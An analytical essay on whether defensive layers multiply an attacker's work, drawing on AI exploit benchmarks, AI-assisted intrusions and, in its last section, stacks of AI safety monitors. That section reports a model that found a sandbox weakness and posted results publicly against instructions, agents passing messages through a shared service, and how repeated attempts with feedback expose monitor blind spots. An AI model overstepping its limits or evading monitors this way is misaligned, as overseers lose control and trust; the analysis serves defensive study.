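Lee and Brumley gave nine AI models 41 V8 flaws and the patch for each. Each model had three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. The researchers left on V8's own sandbox, which confines the memory that holds a web page's data. An automatic grader recorded how far each model got. The last stage is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any code inside V8. In a real browser, that is like taking over one tab, so the browser's outer sandbox would still separate the attacker from the rest of the computer.

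For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws the model took to each stage in at least one of its three runs.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got outside V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
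| Full code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V8's sandbox made the most difference. The eight publicly available models gained control inside it a combined 54 times but escaped only twice. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, escaped in 21 of 35 cases. The sandbox stopped it on 14 of the 23 flaws that it failed to exploit fully.

Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary on the ladder, and put its chance of passing the sandbox at "essentially 1". But they calculate this only from the 21 flaws where it did pass, so the result is circular. It passed the sandbox on 60% of the 35 flaws it took that far. The sandbox was therefore an obstacle even to the strongest model, which failed to pass it on the other 14 flaws.

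In a second version of the test, the software prompted models to continue if they stopped early and to wrap up when they were running out of turns. With these prompts, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but reached full code execution on 16, down from 18. Across both versions, with six runs per flaw in all, Cheng and colleagues count 21 of the 41 flaws as fully exploited.

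The total work looks much more like the sum of the work on each step than the product. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it had usually gained its first control inside V8 by about turn 40, extended that control by turn 60, and finished between turns 110 and 200. By Lee and Brumley's own counts, then, the last step took perhaps 50 to 140 turns and the first about 40, which doesn't support their description of each step as taking roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. The later steps were harder, but the model didn't have to repeat the earlier ones each time it failed.

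The test's rules encourage this. A model could submit its work to the grader as often as it liked and kept the credit for any ability it had demonstrated, which is close to pure stepwise feedback. Someone building an exploit on their own computer also gets this kind of feedback, but has to write the checks themselves.

An average run with Mythos Preview cost $204 in the version without coaching. The 123 runs cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited, counting failed runs. That cost per flaw is about a seventh of Google's prize. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a researcher can win the prize only by being first and attacking the version of V8 that Google is running at the time.

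### With protections off, and then on

In the April 2026 report that announced these abilities, Carlini and colleagues described a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. They withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched. The Linux exploit that took less than a day and cost under $2,000 chained two flaws. Both are impressive, but single successes can't show how often such chains fail.

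Their Firefox test, which used flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine (its equivalent of V8), does give a rate. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that each model had five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of its 250 attempts, or 72.4%, while the earlier Opus 4.6 produced two, or 0.8%. The target was a test program without the browser's sandbox or other backup protections, so the result shows a huge improvement in getting past one layer but doesn't give a rate for getting past the whole browser.

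A larger test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), compares results with and without protections. It包含 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit. With the main protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. The researchers then repeated each model's successful tasks with standard protections on, such as randomized memory layouts and V8's sandbox.

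| Model | Successes with protections off | Successes with protections on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The protections are the same in every row, but they let through none of the weaker models' exploits and more than a quarter of the strongest model's. A miss rate measured against last year's attacker can therefore be badly out of date. The true gap is probably wider, because Mythos Preview's 157 successes include many harder flaws that the weaker models never exploited.

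Not every flaw can lead to code execution, so 157 out of 898 understates how well the model did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a private estimate by the benchmark's creators that 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable with the main protections off. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

Mythos Preview broke into the target 226 times, but 69 of those break-ins used a different flaw from the one it had been given, and Wang and colleagues didn't count them as successes. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of its 210 break-ins. Sometimes a model abandoned its assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. This spoils the measurement in a test, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. A defender who calculates the strength of the layers behind one known flaw leaves out these other routes.

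Extra search is worthwhile only if the searcher can use what it learns. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still adding successes well beyond the second hour.

### The cost of adding protections

An experiment that security researcher Sean Heelan ran in January 2026 bears more directly on cost. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and set them six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. The agents together produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

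Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. That was enough for everything except the hardest scenario, where he turned on seven protections at once, including a randomized memory layout and a sandbox. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens for about $50. He ran four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150.

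If each of the seven protections had only doubled the cost of an exploit, all seven would have raised it 128-fold, from $1 to $128 or from $30 to $3,840. The comparison is imprecise, because the easier scenarios also had some protections and $30 was a limit rather than a typical cost. If the easiest exploits cost only a dollar or so, doubling would fit. But nothing in Heelan's account suggests that each protection added a large increase of its own.

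One reason is that the agents used known gaps in how real programs deploy the protections, as human exploit writers do, instead of breaking the protections one after another. A single well-chosen route can avoid several protections at once, so the effort an exploit takes depends on how hard such a route is to find. A new protection could add a lot of effort if it closes the easiest route, but it would add none if that route already avoids it.

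Heelan is careful about extending his QuickJS results to the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, which have at least ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. He also considers the results weaker evidence about the parts of an intrusion that an agent can't practice offline, such as moving through someone else's network.

### Flaws that stayed flaws

In each of these tests, a model also found or triggered many flaws that it couldn't exploit. In a survey of open-source software, Mythos Preview ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and a handful of more serious ones, and it took full control of ten fully patched targets. When Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, it set aside 60 as unpromising and built exploits for more than half of the other 40.

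The most striking case is the model's failure to attack the Linux kernel remotely, even though it made several thousand scans and found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defense in depth. Yet the model repeatedly took over Linux machines when it started with an ordinary user's account. An attacker with an account can reach much more of the kernel than one who can only send it data over a network, and has many more ways to prepare and observe the machine. The kernel's layers may be excellent against a remote attacker but mediocre against a local one, so no single figure for their strength would be right.

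Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video program FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed since 2010. But the flaw let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Many discovered flaws are like this and should be patched, but counting them as broken layers would exaggerate the danger.

Closed software gave similar results. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could work backward from security patches to exploits for machines that hadn't installed them. It succeeded for eight of 18 Firefox patches. For eight of 21 Windows kernel patches, it built a full chain that took an attacker from a limited account to complete control. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that the model could crash Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, so with at least ten it could crash the machine but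 not take it over. The model produced its first exploit within 31 minutes, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours.

The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release should not be counted as 271 working attacks, and the eight successes in 18 come from too small a sample of patches to show how many of the 271 were exploitable. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, but found that it hadn't uncovered any new classes of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several other AI scanners had already checked curl's code, which suggests that repeated searching by defenders can leave an attacker with less to find.

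The AI companies' safety filters are a layer of defense separate from the target, and Wang and colleagues disabled them for their main experiments. When they turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on and used the default instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. These filters protect against people who use OpenAI's service in the ordinary way, but not against someone with an unfiltered model of similar ability.

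### A network with 32 steps

The layers so far have all been inside one program or one machine, but AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

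It is tempting to turn three runs in ten into a success rate for each step. If all 32 steps are independent and equally hard, and s is the chance of completing each one, then:

s³² = 0.3, so s = 0.3^(1/32) = 96%

The newer version that finished six runs in ten would have a per-step success rate, s, of 98.4%. On this reading, an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubled the model's chance of taking the whole network. By the same calculation, a defender who could lower s to 90% would cut that chance to 3%.

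The most serious reason to doubt the 96% is that the model could retry each step. A step that works one time in five has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, the same as a single try at a step that works 96% of the time. The two would look very different to anyone watching for alerts, because the first produces several failures on average and the second hardly any. Nobody was watching in the simulation, so its results can't be used to tell them apart.

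The rate also depends on how the attack is divided, even when the network stays the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. With that grouping, three successes in ten would mean an 87% chance of passing each milestone.

The steps also do not seem to be equally hard. If each had a 96% chance of success and a run ended at its first failure, the average run would complete about 18 steps, and the average failed run about 12. The actual average was 22. Excluding the three complete runs, the other seven averaged nearly 18. This suggests that most of the difficulty was in the second half of the network, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

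A second simulation shows more clearly that counting layers can mislead about which network is stronger. It represents an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in three runs out of ten, half as often as it finished the 32-step network. The earlier version never finished it and got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers.

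AISI expects that a larger budget would improve these results. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its runs ended at 100 million tokens, as one would expect if work accumulates and the model keeps its gains. *RangeFactory* (2026) finds something similar on a much larger set of 1,148 simulated networks. Surrounding a target with more machines had only a moderate effect on whether an attack succeeded, but attackers spent substantially more effort exploring the extra machines. A bigger budget can overcome that kind of friction. Still, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks within the limit of one hour and 300 turns, even though the researchers had told it how the network was laid out and which flaws to use.

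### Models released since June 2026

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at these tasks, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5. A much larger gain came in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym amounted to a success rate of 17.5%, though the test settings may have differed.

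A perfect score means that, for these 41 flaws, V8's sandbox no longer stopped this attacker. But the flaws were old and public, so the model's training data might have included information about them. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On these, GPT-6 Astra achieved full code execution 39% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 5.5% of the time.

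The score may have dropped from 100% to 39% because familiarity with the old flaws had raised the first score, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, perhaps due to improvements in V8's protections. The published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what a defender with up-to-date software faced in September, and it is about seven times the previous model's rate. GPT-6 Astra also discovered two unreported flaws during the test and used them in a chain.

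Experts working for OpenAI then tested the model against a complete, well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It built an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results show that the model can break through layered defenses like these, but not how often or at what cost, because OpenAI does not report failed attempts or costs.

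### Adding, multiplying or neither

Each stage of an exploit mostly adds to the total work rather than multiplying it. In ExploitBench, the model kept each gain and moved on to the next stage, and in the network simulations, using more tokens led to more completed steps. Heelan's costs are also consistent with this pattern, though some multiplication remains possible. None of these tests gives much support to the idea that each extra layer multiplies an attacker's work by a large factor.

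Success rates are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview passed the four transitions in ExploitBench 90%, 95%, 60% and 86% of the time, with each rate measured only on the flaws that got that far. Conditional rates like these always multiply to the overall rate, here 44%, or 18 of 41 flaws exploited, so the match is no evidence for the multiplication claim. The results also don't show how strong the sandbox is on its own, because a model could only try to escape it using flaws that had already got it inside.

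There is better evidence on whether attempts are independent, and it shows that they aren't. Mythos Preview got outside V8's sandbox in 41 of its 123 runs, or one in three. If every run on every flaw had had that same chance, three runs would have produced at least one success on about 29 flaws:

41 × (1 − (2/3)³) ≈ 29

The actual number was 21. The successes clustered on some flaws, where the model typically succeeded in two runs out of three, while it failed every time on 20 others. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this clustering when some inputs are harder than others. An attacker therefore gains less from repeating an attack on the same flaw than the formula for independent attempts suggests, and much more from choosing the right flaw.

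Different attackers also succeed on many of the same flaws. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with 91 in common. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared about 21 of the 898 flaws tested, or 32 if we count only the roughly 65% that are exploitable at all. A defender who tests a system with one model will therefore find many of the weaknesses that another would use, but not all. GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model did.

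ExploitGym could also test the multiplication claim, because researchers can turn its protections on and off separately. The published results compare having none of them on with having the standard set on. On V8, where the standard set is a randomized memory layout and the sandbox, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits (45%) still worked with both on. If the two protections are independent and equally strong, each should let through about 67% of the exploits on its own. If one alone lets through 45%, the other adds nothing against this attacker.

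## What recorded intrusions show

Running organizations differ from laboratory targets in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. They have people who watch for intruders and can throw them out, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. They also have old servers, shared passwords and permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. Records of real intrusions in 2026 suggest that AI agents are very good at finding this kind of neglect, but the records contain much less evidence about how well the layers held elsewhere.

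### More attacks through old weaknesses

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in its statement *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). The attackers were misusing agent software designed for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't. But the software works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, costs little to run and learns from its failures immediately. Because it learns from its failures, the numbers of attempts needed to get through each layer of defense are added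 together instead of multiplied.

The NCSC adds that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. If so, most victims had a missing or neglected layer rather than a sound one that AI overcame. This is reassuring about well-maintained layers, but an organization has to maintain them on every system. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of being properly maintained. There is still a 63% chance that at least one has a gap. If exactly one does, a person who checks 20 systems at random has a 2% chance of finding it, while a program that checks all 1,000 will reach it. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

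Attackers can do this without the best models. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike describes dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, often running older open models with weak safeguards. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without suggesting where to look. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

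The timing of these reports shows how slowly such evidence arrives. On September 22, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) still found no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC dated its marked rise in AI-assisted incidents to September. The accounts may not conflict, since the earlier ones concern attacks in general. But victims take time to discover and report an intrusion, so a low count of recorded attacks in a given month is weak evidence that few occurred. By December the agency had issued a stronger warning for all organizations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands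 a response* (NCSC, 2026).

### What the counts leave out

Ten times as many attempts against the same layers will produce about ten times as many breaches, so a rise in breaches doesn't necessarily mean the layers have weakened. To tell whether attempts increased or a larger share got through, we would need to count the failed attempts, which organizations rarely report or even notice.

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers used an open-source agent framework called Cairn. The attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organizations, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. That is a success rate of at most 53%, which would be alarming if it held for organizations in general.

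EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the campaign consisted of 25 operations, and that the investigators couldn't link all of them to a target. The true success rate is lower than the recorded one if the unlinked operations failed against other organizations, and higher if some successes left no trace. The attackers may also have picked targets that looked weak. "Access or data" can mean getting past a single layer, so the recorded rate isn't a joint miss rate for a whole stack.

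Breach records are even less helpful about individual layers, because an investigator reconstructs the route that worked. If the intruder went around three of five layers, the reconstruction can't show whether those three would have stopped him or how many other intruders they had already stopped. So nobody can use these records to calculate how often layers fail together, which is the figure that matters most for the multiplication claim.

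### How ordinary weaknesses join into a path

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), Unit 42's account of a ransom attack, is more informative because it follows one intruder through many layers. It describes AI agents that each worked on a different layer of a company's defenses toward a shared goal. The agents started from an interface open to the internet and reached the company's source code, its most powerful credentials, the system that builds its software and the master keys to its AI services. They used more than 50 known techniques but no previously unknown flaw. The attack took less than ten hours, and Cruz and colleagues estimate that human operators would normally need about two weeks. At the attacker's request, the agents left behind an 80-page audit of the company's security that listed dozens of the weaknesses they had exploited.

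The attacker told Unit 42 about the AI models during ransom negotiations, when a criminal has reasons to exaggerate. The claim is believable, though, because Cruz and colleagues also found indirect signs of it, including scripts that looked machine-written and requests to several models at once. The two weeks for a human team are an estimate, since no human team carried out the same attack for comparison, and Palo Alto Networks sells defenses against this kind of threat. Even if a human team needed only one week, the agents would have been about 17 times as fast.

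A company may tolerate each of the weaknesses in a case like this because none of them leads anywhere alone. An account with more permissions than its owner needs does no harm until someone takes it over. An exposed service may look unimportant if the machine behind it holds no valuable data. But if that machine stores a password for the overprivileged account, an attacker can use the two together to get past several layers. Finding such routes takes only the patience to try many tedious combinations and remember what each one gave. The company was therefore relying, perhaps without knowing it, on the search being too tedious for attackers.

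A simple model shows how much thoroughness can matter. Let m be the average number of further systems that an intruder can take over from each one he already holds. If m is less than 1, the intrusion tends to die out, and the average number of systems lost, including the first, is:

systems lost = 1 / (1 − m)

Suppose each system has three openings to other systems, and a hurried person finds one in five of them. Then m is 0.6 and the company loses 2.5 systems on average. An agent that is twice as thorough finds two in five and raises m to 1.2. The formula no longer applies, because an intrusion that would usually have stayed small can now keep growing until it runs out of systems to reach. If the company removed half of the openings, m would fall back to 0.6. Real networks are finite and uneven, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they support the Cloud Security Alliance's advice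 to delete paths before strengthening layers.

In several other cases, people also gained access first and agents did the rest. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes another Unit 42 study, which covered more than ten campaigns between July and September. In every campaign, the attackers broke in through a vulnerable web application and then handed control to an agent. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a similar case, which Google's investigators traced to a suspected criminal who broke into an organization's cloud systems before assembling a team of agents. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own errors along the way.

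Heelan considered his laboratory results weaker evidence about whether agents could move through someone else's network, but by the summer agents were doing so in real intrusions. Google still hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack when it published its September report. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google had seen one by November 16.

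Some attackers also keep their progress from one attempt to the next. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May, about a dozen agents inside a customer's network were developing malware, saving every result and improving on it in the next round. Agent frameworks can also spread progress between attackers. Martin names six that the NCSC has seen in use, and the most prominent, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October breach at the European Commission. Lohn's favorable result assumed that each attacker learns alone, but attackers who use the same framework all benefit when someone improves it, even though they don't share stolen passwords.

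Strong models also use ordinary routes, since a model that can build an exploit chain doesn't need one when a password is exposed. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Whether only speed has changed

Many practitioners conclude that the fundamentals of security have not changed. Goldfarb takes this view in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* (2026) and still recommends defense in depth. In its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), the NCSC likewise expects attackers to pursue the same goals with more speed, scale and efficiency. Unit 42 is more pessimistic, arguing that the advantage has moved from defenders to attackers and that organizations are unprepared (Kapko, *Unit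 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, 2026).

Both sides mostly agree about the facts but differ over how much an attacker's speed matters. That depends on what a layer is for. Speed doesn't help an attacker reach a disconnected service or exploit a patched flaw, but it does weaken a layer that protects only by delaying attackers.

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, so an intruder who needed two weeks had about an even chance of finishing before being noticed. If defenders are equally likely to notice an intruder in any hour, one who needs ten hours has a 98% chance. This estimate is rough because Mandiant's cases leave out most intrusions that alarms stopped early. Still, if an organization relied on spotting intruders within a couple of weeks, the delay its defenses impose would give it almost no protection against the attack that Cruz and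 colleagues describe.

The calculation ignores how noisy the agents are, which is the best news for defenders. The NCSC calls their activity easy to detect, and Google found that its automated attackers traded stealth for speed. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also reports that agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. To lower the 98% to 50%, an agent would have to be about 34 times as noticeable per hour as the intruders behind Mandiant's median. Working faster would account for part of that increase. One agent in the campaigns that Faisal describes ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds, compared with a median gap of 23.9 seconds while a person was in control.

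In Lohn's model of an attacker who learns, alarms respond to the attacker's actions rather than to the time they take. If alarms work this way, speed doesn't help an attacker avoid detection, and a clumsy agent that makes many failed attempts is easier to catch than a careful person.

But the defender still needs time to respond to an alert, and a faster attack doesn't shorten that time. Suppose an alarm goes off halfway through an attack, and the staff need 24 hours to investigate it and shut the intruder out. In a two-week attack, they would finish with six days to spare. In a ten-hour attack, they would finish 19 hours too late. If that attack began at eight in the evening, it would be over by six the next morning, perhaps before anyone had read the alert. A defense that relies on delay therefore needs faster containment as well as good detection, but published figures usually give the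 time taken to notice an intruder rather than the time taken to remove him.

If defenders automate containment, small, reversible measures seem like a better place to start, such as suspending one account until someone has checked it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends faster defense and real-time monitoring of how systems behave. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, doubts that autonomous defenses are mature enough to rely on, and therefore expects AI to favor attackers in the short term. An attacker loses little when an agent breaks something in a stranger's network, but a defensive program that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Even ordinary repairs carry this risk when people rush them. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI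 had found.

Attackers can also trade some speed for stealth. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may favor stealth, and in some of Mandiant's cases patient human intruders already go unnoticed for more than a year. An agent that spread 800 commands over two weeks would run one about every 25 minutes. The defender would regain two weeks in which to respond, but waiting would take the attacker almost no effort, and each command would be much harder to distinguish from normal activity.

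## What follows for stacks of AI monitors and controls

A company that runs its own AI agents has a similar detection problem, because a misbehaving agent already has an account and mostly issues ordinary commands. To catch one, developers use AI monitors, programs (often language models) that check another AI system's outputs or actions. Monitoring is one of four layers of defense in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The others are alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, and safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions. The attacker can be a user who wants forbidden help or the model itself.

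The case for distrusting stacks of AI monitors has three premises. People estimate how often a stack will miss an attack by multiplying the miss rates of its monitors. Monitors built on similar language models share errors, so they fail together more often than that estimate implies. Attempts to get past them may also take little effort and reveal useful information, which would let an attacker find the shared errors. If all three are true, people probably overestimate how much protection the stack provides.

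### Errors that language models share

The second premise has the most evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. On one, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

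These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often two monitors both miss an attack, and a monitor that answers yes or no can miss one in only one way. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict. Still, the agreement suggests that models often go wrong for the same reasons.

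Buying monitors from different companies may help less than defenders hope. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs did. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. Better monitors should miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of the attacks they still miss may be the same ones.

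Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is closer to a stack of layers. Up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, the share of applicants rejected by all 20 firms would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. In the simulation it was about 20%. Since 0.75ⁿ is 20% when n is about 5.6, an applicant was as likely to be rejected by all 20 firms as by fewer than six independent ones. This comparison overstates the shared error, because weak applicants deserve rejection everywhere and two firms could pick the same model. But these two effects probably don't explain the whole gap, which is more than sixtyfold.

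When one model graded other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company or family. A monitor may therefore be worst at noticing mistakes made by closely related models.

Spotting a dangerous action is a different task from answering quiz questions or ranking résumés. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which language models judging agents' actions missed the same dangerous ones far more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. When a rule-based check was paired with a model, the rate of shared misses was close to the prediction. The test did not include an adversary who adapted to the checks.

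### Three monitors and one blind spot

Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and that two of those ten percentage points are a blind spot that all three share. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 fall in the blind spot and get past every monitor. Each monitor also misses 800 of the other 9,800, and we can assume that these misses are independent. The number of attacks that get past all three is:

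200 + 9,800 × (800/9,800)³ ≈ 205

The joint miss rate is therefore about 2.05%, whereas multiplying the monitors' individual miss rates gives 0.1%. A fourth monitor of the same kind would stop only about five of the 205 attacks that the first three miss. If the monitors were fully independent, adding the fourth would cut the joint miss rate to a tenth.

A much worse monitor could be more useful. One that catches only half of all attacks, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce the number that get through to about 103.

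An attacker who tries attacks at random needs about 49 attempts on average to get past all three monitors, and 97% of the successful attacks will be in the blind spot. If the attacker then tries variations of whatever worked, most of those will be in the blind spot too.

A developer can discover this problem without an enormous test by running all three monitors on the same attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 20 will get past all three, compared with the one predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates.

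### Attempts under the operator's control

Whether attempts take little effort and reveal useful information depends partly on whoever runs the AI system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model built to work alone for long periods. It often kept trying when a restriction stopped it, whereas earlier models would give up and return to the user. In one internal test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results publicly, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI warns that such a model can learn the blind spots of a system that approves its actions.

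Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the model may be able to do every task needed for the harms in the report if it has enough computing power, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. A monitor that Anthropic uses during training held up against single attempts to disguise bad behavior, but not against repeated attempts with feedback. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can prevent repeated attempts.

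An AI system runs on computers that its operator controls, so the operator can limit the number of attempts, which a company defending its network against strangers can't do. In the example of the three monitors, five random attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a hundred have an 87% chance. The limit has to apply to all of a model's actions, because the operator can't count attempts that the monitors miss.

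Such a limit is hardest to enforce when developers use models on a large scale. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's document, reports that training involves huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually, and that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. Once a model is public, many more people can try to misuse it, and one person may open several accounts. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the operator can no longer enforce any limit.

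An operator can also withhold feedback. Blocking an action unavoidably shows the model that the action failed. A monitor that reviews records afterward need not reveal anything, but it can't prevent the harm. Anthropic uses both kinds of safeguard, and argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors because the model doesn't know about them and gets no feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these protections depend significantly on obscurity and would be less effective if someone planted the relevant information in the model's training data. It also withholds details of the weaknesses from the public version of its report, partly to keep them out of future training data.

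Training can undo this advantage. Reinforcement learning, a standard training method, is an automated search for behavior that earns a higher score. The model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scores better. If a monitor's verdict affects the score, the search will also reward behavior that the monitor fails to detect. Anthropic avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. But a technical error gave the scoring programs access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this made the model better at hiding its reasoning.

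Feedback to one copy of a model does less damage if the other copies never receive it. Anthropic expects that a person would probably notice a complex plan spreading to hundreds of copies over several days, because the copies communicate mostly through text that people or monitors read. This expectation seems reasonable for channels the operator knows about. But in July 2026, during the incident in which a model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate passed messages through a shared internal service.

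### When one alarm is enough

An AI operator who catches a model attacking can stop every copy of it, whereas an intruder expelled from a network may return the next day. A monitor that misses most attacks can therefore still be useful if the model attacks more than once. For example, a monitor that has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of catching at least one attempt in ten.

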